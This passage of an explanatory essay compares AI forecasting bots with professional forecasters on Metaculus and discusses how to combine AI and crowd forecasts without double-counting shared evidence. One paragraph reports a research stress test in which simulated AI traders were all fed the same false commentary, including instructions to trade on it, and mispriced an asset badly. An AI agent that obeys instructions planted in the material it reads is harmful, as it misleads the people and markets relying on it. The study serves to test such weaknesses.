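where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the human team gave to it. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.75), or about −22. A peer score applies the same idea to a whole tournament, measuring how well a forecaster did against everyone else on each question. Zero is average for the field, so a peer score depends on who else entered.

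| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. The summer interval in the table was calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported, and it allows for a real lead of about 6 points for either side.

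The four quarterly results from 2024 and 2025 showed no sign that the bots were catching up with the professionals, but in the spring results the gap almost closed. When Good Judgment replied to the parity claim in July, it cited the Metaculus professionals' lead "by a large margin", but the spring analysis, published in September, made that evidence out of date. Better systems around the models were probably one reason for the change. For most of the tournaments' history, one of Metaculus's simple in-house bots had reached the top ten, but in spring the best of them came 18th.

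In spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 questions, even though the average difference was so close to zero. If each side had an even chance of winning each question, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The professionals were usually a little more accurate, but the bots nearly matched them on average because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

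With a logarithmic score, such questions can have a large effect on the average. If the bots give an event 2%, the professionals give it 10% and it happens, the bots score −161 on that question. That alone would lower their average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, more than the gap in spring.

Humans and bots also need to enter their forecasts in the same way. In spring the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on continuous numerical questions, although these samples were small. Some numerical questions allow only whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Bots submit forecasts through software and can put all their probability on whole numbers. People have to draw a smooth curve on a screen, which puts some of their probability on impossible values like 61.5. Metaculus changes the question format when it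 notices this problem, because the bots' advantage there doesn't come from forecasting skill.

### Ranking people and bots individually

The professionals have done better against the bots in individual rankings than in team scores. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, even though the two teams' scores were nearly equal. In summer, four of the ten ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

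The rules help to explain why the spring results looked so different. Because professionals could see one another's forecasts, each one's score reflected some of the group's judgment. Averaging their forecasts then helped less, since the forecasts had already moved closer together. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could still improve accuracy. The best spring bot scored −4.5 alone against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The individual ranking therefore exaggerates how much better a professional would be than a bot if both worked alone.

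In Metaculus's ranking of plain models, which uses a fixed prompt, the best model in May 2026 was about 16 peer-score points behind the professionals, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that this ranking leaves out specialised forecasting systems. It is therefore a better guide to what someone gets from a simple prompt than to the best that AI can do.

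In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals on the same questions. Preseen placed third in spring 2026. On August 20, with the summer cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots from Cassi and Mantic were fourth and fifth. De Neufville, who reported these standings and works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is equal to human forecasters.

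A cup has too few questions to identify the best forecaster reliably. The spring cup had about fifty. Lu cites a calculation that in a tournament of that length, a forecaster whose answers contained a lot of random error would still beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky.

Cup rankings also reward answering more questions. In the spring cup, a Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But most people answered only some of the questions, while a bot can answer nearly all of them. Among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the same bot was still 33rd, which is below the median.

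## Relying on an AI that has read the crowd

Suppose a company will sign a contract only if it is at least 80% sure that a regulator will approve a merger. A prediction market puts the chance at 70%, and so does an AI. If the AI worked from separate evidence, the two forecasts together support a probability of about 84%, and the company should sign. If the AI copied the market, the two forecasts support only 70%, and the company should not sign.

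### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation uses odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose approval and rejection would be equally likely without any evidence, so the odds start at 1. If evidence moves a market from there to 70%, it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If an AI reaches 70% from separate evidence, that evidence multiplies the odds by another 7/3. The combined odds are 49/9, a probability of about 84%.

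This assumes that the two sets of evidence are independent given the outcome. Among mergers that regulators approve, for example, the AI must be no more likely to find good signs when the market has found them. The combined probability also depends on how often regulators approve such mergers. If they approve 60%, the odds start at 1.5, and each forecaster's evidence multiplies them by only 1.56. The combined probability is then 78%, and the company shouldn't sign. If they approve 70%, neither forecaster's evidence has moved the odds, and the combined probability stays at 70%.

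We can't tell from two forecasts alone how much evidence the forecasters shared. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

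When the evidence partly overlaps, the answer is in between. If each forecaster sees two heads and answers 4/5, the best combined forecast is 4/5 if they saw the same two flips, 8/9 if they had one flip in common and 16/17 if they had none. Satopää and colleagues built a general model for calculating how far to move an average forecast away from 50% for a given amount of overlap.

An AI that has read the market price may also find new evidence. Suppose it starts from the market's 70% and finds a document, unknown to traders, that doubles the odds. Its forecast should then be 82%, which already includes the market's evidence. A company that treated the market and the AI as independent would multiply their odds and get 92%. Averaging the two forecasts would give 76% and lose half of the AI's correction. If the company trusts the AI's reading of the document, it should use the 82%.

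### Several AIs with similar errors

Asking more AIs helps less if they make the same mistakes. If N forecasters have errors of the same size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the statistician Leslie Kish. With a correlation of 0.5, three forecasters are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only about two.

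*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

The paper's correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors exaggerates how similar the models are, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give unrelated answers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions that resolve yes half the time. Each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, of which 0.25 comes from the shared outcome. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their answers are unrelated. The paper compares its 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to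 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

AI forecasts may also be getting closer to human ones. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, cite a finding by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber (2026) that more accurate language-model forecasts tend to correlate more with human crowd forecasts. This needn't mean that better models copy the crowd more, since accurate forecasters tend to agree anyway. Someone who wants to use an AI to check the crowd needs to know whether the two make the same mistakes, which a correlation between their forecasts doesn't show.

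Choosing AIs for their differences as well as their accuracy can therefore improve forecasts. Peng and colleagues used ForecastBench data to compare models in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models beat the group's strongest model when their forecasts were combined using weights learned from earlier questions. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when people can be sure of benefiting from an AI without knowing how good it is. They assume the AI has some relevant information. If its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's, a small adjustment towards what is new in the AI's forecast will help on average. If they do, the AI has to be better informed, or the person less accurate, before an improvement is guaranteed.

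One test used people's predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. When a GPT-5 model was told to reason as a contrarian, its mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation between its errors and the people's fell from 0.22 to −0.34. Combining its predictions with the people's then scored 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 before (lower is better). The people's predictions alone, after calibration, scored 0.00524. The less accurate version of the AI was therefore more useful to someone who already had the human forecasts, though the gain was tiny.

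Byun and Wilder also report an error correlation of 0.96 between people and AI on ForecastBench. The human forecasts in their data had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what always answering 50% would score, so something is probably wrong with the data and the correlation deserves little weight.

### Information cascades

Copying can do more harm when other people copy the copies. Two 1992 economics papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explained how sensible people can make the same mistake by copying one another.

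In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Public information slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better. The one person whose private information favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had information favouring A. This cancels out her own information, so she relies on the public information and goes to A too. She would have gone to A whatever her private information was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same holds for everyone after, so all 100 people go to A.

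Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called this an informational cascade, and their model can be used to calculate how often a cascade is wrong. Suppose each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and the second person tosses a coin if their clue conflicts with the first person's choice. The first two people both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.195. In either case, everyone after them copies their choice. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. The cascade is therefore right 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, of the time. A thousand people choosing in sequence do only slightly better than one person with a single clue, although a majority vote based on all their clues would almost always be right.

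A prediction market has some protection against this. In the restaurant example, people see only which option others chose, and nobody gains by going against the queue. In a market, traders who disagree with a price can expect to profit by betting against it, and their bets move it. An AI that agrees with the price has no reason to trade, so it doesn't move the price.

AI traders could still distort a market if they all relied on the same false information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in an asset whose true value they controlled. Claude or Gemini models traded alongside others that traded at random. When the models received ordinary market commentary, prices stayed closer to the true value than with random traders alone. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments, all claiming that the published estimate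 of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

This was a harsh test, because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate and no trader had a better source. But it still illustrates a weakness, because adding traders mostly cancels out unrelated mistakes but not a mistake they all share. In a separate experiment with seven models, Ross and colleagues found that the more capable models behaved more alike, even after accounting for their shared response to the gap between price and value.

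A mistake can also spread through the people who consult AI. Suppose a careless trade moves a thinly traded market from 50% to 65%. An AI reads the price and tells a user 65%, and the user enters 65% on a forecasting platform. A journalist then reports that the market and the platform agree, and the next AI to read the news finds two sources for 65%, though both figures came from the same careless trade.

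Researchers have not shown that AI influences crowd forecasts on a large scale. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After allowing for the crowd's movement towards the actual outcome, each 10-point gap between an AI's forecast and the crowd's was associated with a shift of 0.2 points towards the AI (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Its second reading of each crowd forecast also came from early 2023, when few forecasters had been using AI for long, so it doesn't show how much AI influences crowds today.

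### People with an AI assistant

Consulting an AI can make people's forecasts more accurate. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant designed to give advice like a superforecaster, and others could consult one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both groups with forecasting assistants were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group.

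Oddly, the deliberately bad assistant helped almost as much as the good one, partly because of one unusual question. Without that question, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. Both assistants also ran on a better model than the control group's, so the experiment can't separate the value of forecasting advice from that of a better model. With only six questions, the size of the gain is uncertain.

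The researchers also tested whether the assistants weakened the crowd by making people's forecasts too similar, but the data did not consistently support this. It could happen in principle, because averaging helps a crowd less when its members disagree less. In a hypothetical example, an assistant improves the mean individual Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15 but reduces the gain from averaging from 0.06 to 0.02. The mean individual score improves by 25%, but the crowd's score improves by only 7%, from 0.14 to 0.13. A larger loss of diversity could make the crowd's forecasts worse even if every member improved.

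The benefit probably also varies from person to person. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small Polymarket study, found that the value of pairing people with AI depended on the person's skills.

### Questions without a crowd

A company deciding whether to launch a product usually has no prediction market price to give the AI. If the AI earned its public record with prices in its prompt, that record is a poor guide to how it will do here. Its scores with prices hidden, or on dataset questions, are a better guide, especially if the topics and time spans are similar. They measure how well the AI finds and weighs public evidence, but the company's decision may depend on private information, such as internal sales figures or an engineer's doubts.

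*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It compared rankings of business ventures by people and 20 language models with how the ventures later did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model. Combining its ranking with the best human's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than Gemini's alone, and no other combination in the study beat Gemini either. But a company that has to choose a model in advance might pick a worse one, and combining several would reduce that risk.

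A company can also use its own smaller questions to test an AI, such as whether each delivery will arrive on time. Suppose the AI's Brier score is 0.04 better than that of always forecasting the supplier's usual on-time rate, and the difference on each delivery has a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 unrelated deliveries, the advantage would be two standard errors above zero. That would be good evidence that the company can trust the AI on the next delivery, but much weaker evidence that it can trust the AI on a product launch.

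Forecasts about distant events are harder to check. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI how likely it was that the US rate of common colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. Its forecast was 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the three forecasters may have relied on the same evidence. They had no market price to copy, but FutureSearch mentioned in its explanation that experts did not expect a cold vaccine within five years. Human forecasts had therefore influenced its answer and may have influenced the other two.

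Even in 2040, we will learn little from the outcome about whether 7% was a good forecast. If the rate hasn't halved, a forecast of 7% will score 0.0049 and a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001. We would need many of the AI's 7% forecasts to find out whether they should have been 1%. Out of 100 events given a 7% chance, we would expect about seven to happen if the AI was right and about one if the true chance was 1%. Checking earlier steps, such as whether a promising treatment has reached large clinical trials by 2030, would give some evidence sooner, but it wouldn't test the AI's judgment about whether people would use the treatment.

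Alexander also asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Alexander's movement is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, and he didn't give up hope. He thought the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and noted that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views.

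His reason for doubt is sound, but it applies to the forecast about colds too. A 14-year forecast about unproven medical technology is also very different from the forecasts about elections and wars on which people have tested these systems. The safest way to avoid trusting only welcome answers is to decide, before asking an AI, which kinds of question it can be trusted on.

### Asking before and after

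When a crowd forecast exists, a user can first ask the AI for its own forecast, keeping the market price out of the prompt, blocking market sites, and saving the answer with the time and the search log. The user can then give the AI the current price, ask for a revised forecast, and save that too. The order matters because an AI that has seen the price can't reliably ignore it, and models that see an outside forecast before making their own add less to it.

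Suppose the AI forecasts 50% before seeing a market price of 70%, and 66% afterwards. Someone who sees only the 66% might think the AI had confirmed the market's forecast, when its own research had led it to 50%. Anyone who passes on the 66% should therefore also give the first forecast, the market price and when it was recorded, and the main sources. The log may show that even the first forecast wasn't fully independent, for example because the AI had read a news article that quoted the odds.

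Recording both versions also shows over time how best to combine the AI's forecasts with the market's, which models don't always do well themselves. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17 to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Newer models may use a crowd forecast better, which a user can check by comparing the AI's revised forecasts with a simple average of its original forecasts and the crowd's.

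Someone who only wants the best available probability has a good argument for letting the AI read everything from the start. More information never makes an ideal forecaster worse on average, and market prices are among the most useful information available. The models that Afifi and colleagues tested did much worse without them. A person with one question and no record of past forecasts can't work out the best weights for combining forecasts anyway, and asking the AI twice costs more.

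This argument is right about the final forecast, which should use the price. But real models aren't ideal forecasters. ForecastBench's baseline models, given the price in their prompts, did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged, so on a busy market a user may do better to read the price directly. Asking for a forecast first also doesn't stop the AI from reading everything afterwards, and the extra forecast would cost about $8 at FutureSearch's price. That is probably a waste of money for someone who will act on the AI's final number alone. But the company with the merger also has the market's forecast and needs to know whether the AI's forecast is a second piece of evidence, so for a user like that the extra forecast is worth paying for.
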